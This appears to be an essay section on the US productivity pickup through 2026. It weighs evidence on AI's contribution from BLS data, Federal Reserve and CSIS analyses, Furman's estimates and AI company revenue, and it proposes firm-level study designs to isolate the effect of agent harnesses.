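US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December the bureau raised that figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and raised the quarter's annualised growth rate from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

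Sources disagree about how much of the recent pickup in productivity growth comes from AI. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms moved from the costly part of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

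Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, or because firms use their existing people and machines more intensively. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes both effects. That measure grew by 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. This is strong evidence against a large technology gain up to that point, but it does not rule out a small one, because losses elsewhere, including those from learning to use AI, could have offset it.

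In the interview with 冯, Furman takes a position between these views. He thinks AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. He expects growth in output per hour to settle at about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has separately raised US GDP by about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which do not count towards US GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices also increased demand, and he estimates that the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model, which he notes in *What If?* tends to show small responses and handles shocks that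 affect many industries less well.

Neither figure includes what people produced with AI. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the calculation. A harness that halved the computing power needed for each task could even lower the 0.3%, if firms responded by building fewer data centres.

Company accounts show little gain for most firms. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) cites the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Competition could keep some gains from showing up in these figures. If every firm in an industry uses agents to produce 5% more per worker and cuts its prices by 5%, margins and revenue per worker barely change, and customers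 get the benefit.

### AI companies' revenue

Revenue shows whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers revenue to benchmarks because it is harder to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

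Part of that acceleration may come from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If a company with 80% of the market grows 3.5-fold every year and a rival with 20% grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

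Revenue also leaves out most of the value when AI is cheap. Todd estimates that Claude Code can do an hour-long programming task for $0.30, while a person would charge $30. If the customer would have paid the $30, Anthropic's revenue leaves out the other $29.70 of benefit. If a new harness halves the tokens needed, revenue from the same tasks falls to $0.15 each while the customer's output stays the same. Total revenue rises only if customers more than double the number of tasks they delegate.

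AI revenue can also overstate economic output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code grew much faster than the number of merged code changes. Some of that spending replaced spending on Cursor, and some probably paid for experiments or failed runs. Adding up the revenue of AI companies also counts some money twice, because a firm that sells a coding agent pays part of its revenue to the company that supplies the model.

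### Isolating the harness

A harness gain of plausible size would be too small to see in the national data. In the first example above, a 40% saving on 3% of output added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, no more than the December revision to a single year's productivity figure. If harnesses accounted for a third of the 0.5 points that Furman attributes to AI since 2019, their contribution over the whole period would be about half that revision.

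Better statistics would not isolate the effect of harnesses, because the national accounts record sales and hours worked, not which version of a harness a firm used. New harnesses and new models often arrive together, and an update can reach every customer within days, leaving no similar group without it for comparison. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat that part of the rise as inflation, measured output leaves out the improvement. Much of what agents produce also never becomes a finished product, as the gap between code output and software releases shows.

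Firms' own records could provide better evidence. Researchers would need the date of each change to a firm's harness, confirmation that the model stayed the same, and figures for sales, hours and prices before and after. They could then compare firms that changed their harnesses with similar firms that used the same model and had not yet changed theirs.

Measuring how a harness affects a firm's productivity requires data on sales, prices and hours worked. Suppose that after a change of harness, a firm's sales rise by 4%, its prices fall by 6% and its hours fall by 2%. Its revenue per hour has risen by about 6%, but its output per hour has risen by about 13%, because each dollar of sales now represents more output. The hours have to include the time people spend reviewing the agents' results and learning the new harness. Otherwise the firm will seem more productive whenever work moves from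 producing things to checking them.

Software faults could serve as natural experiments. One Claude Code update, for example, made the same model more expensive to run until a patch fixed it. Among firms that paid by the token, researchers could compare those that installed the faulty version with those that skipped it, to see whether the first group delegated less to the agent and whether its output fell. A fault lasting a few days would show how firms respond to higher costs, but probably not how their sales respond.

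Sales may take months to change, and AI companies release new models in that time. Todd notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. A study would therefore need firms that agree to stay on one model, or an AI company willing to keep an old one available. Firms that adopt new harnesses early may also be better managed, so an AI company would ideally choose at random which customers get a new harness first.

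Such a study would need roughly 1,600 firms in each group to detect a 2-point gain in productivity growth, if that growth normally varies between firms by about 20 percentage points. AI companies have that many business customers and know which version each one runs, but statistical agencies hold the data on sales, hours and prices. The two would have to link their records. Even then, a firm that gains sales may be taking them from competitors, so to estimate the effect on national output, researchers would also need to track sales and prices across the whole industry.
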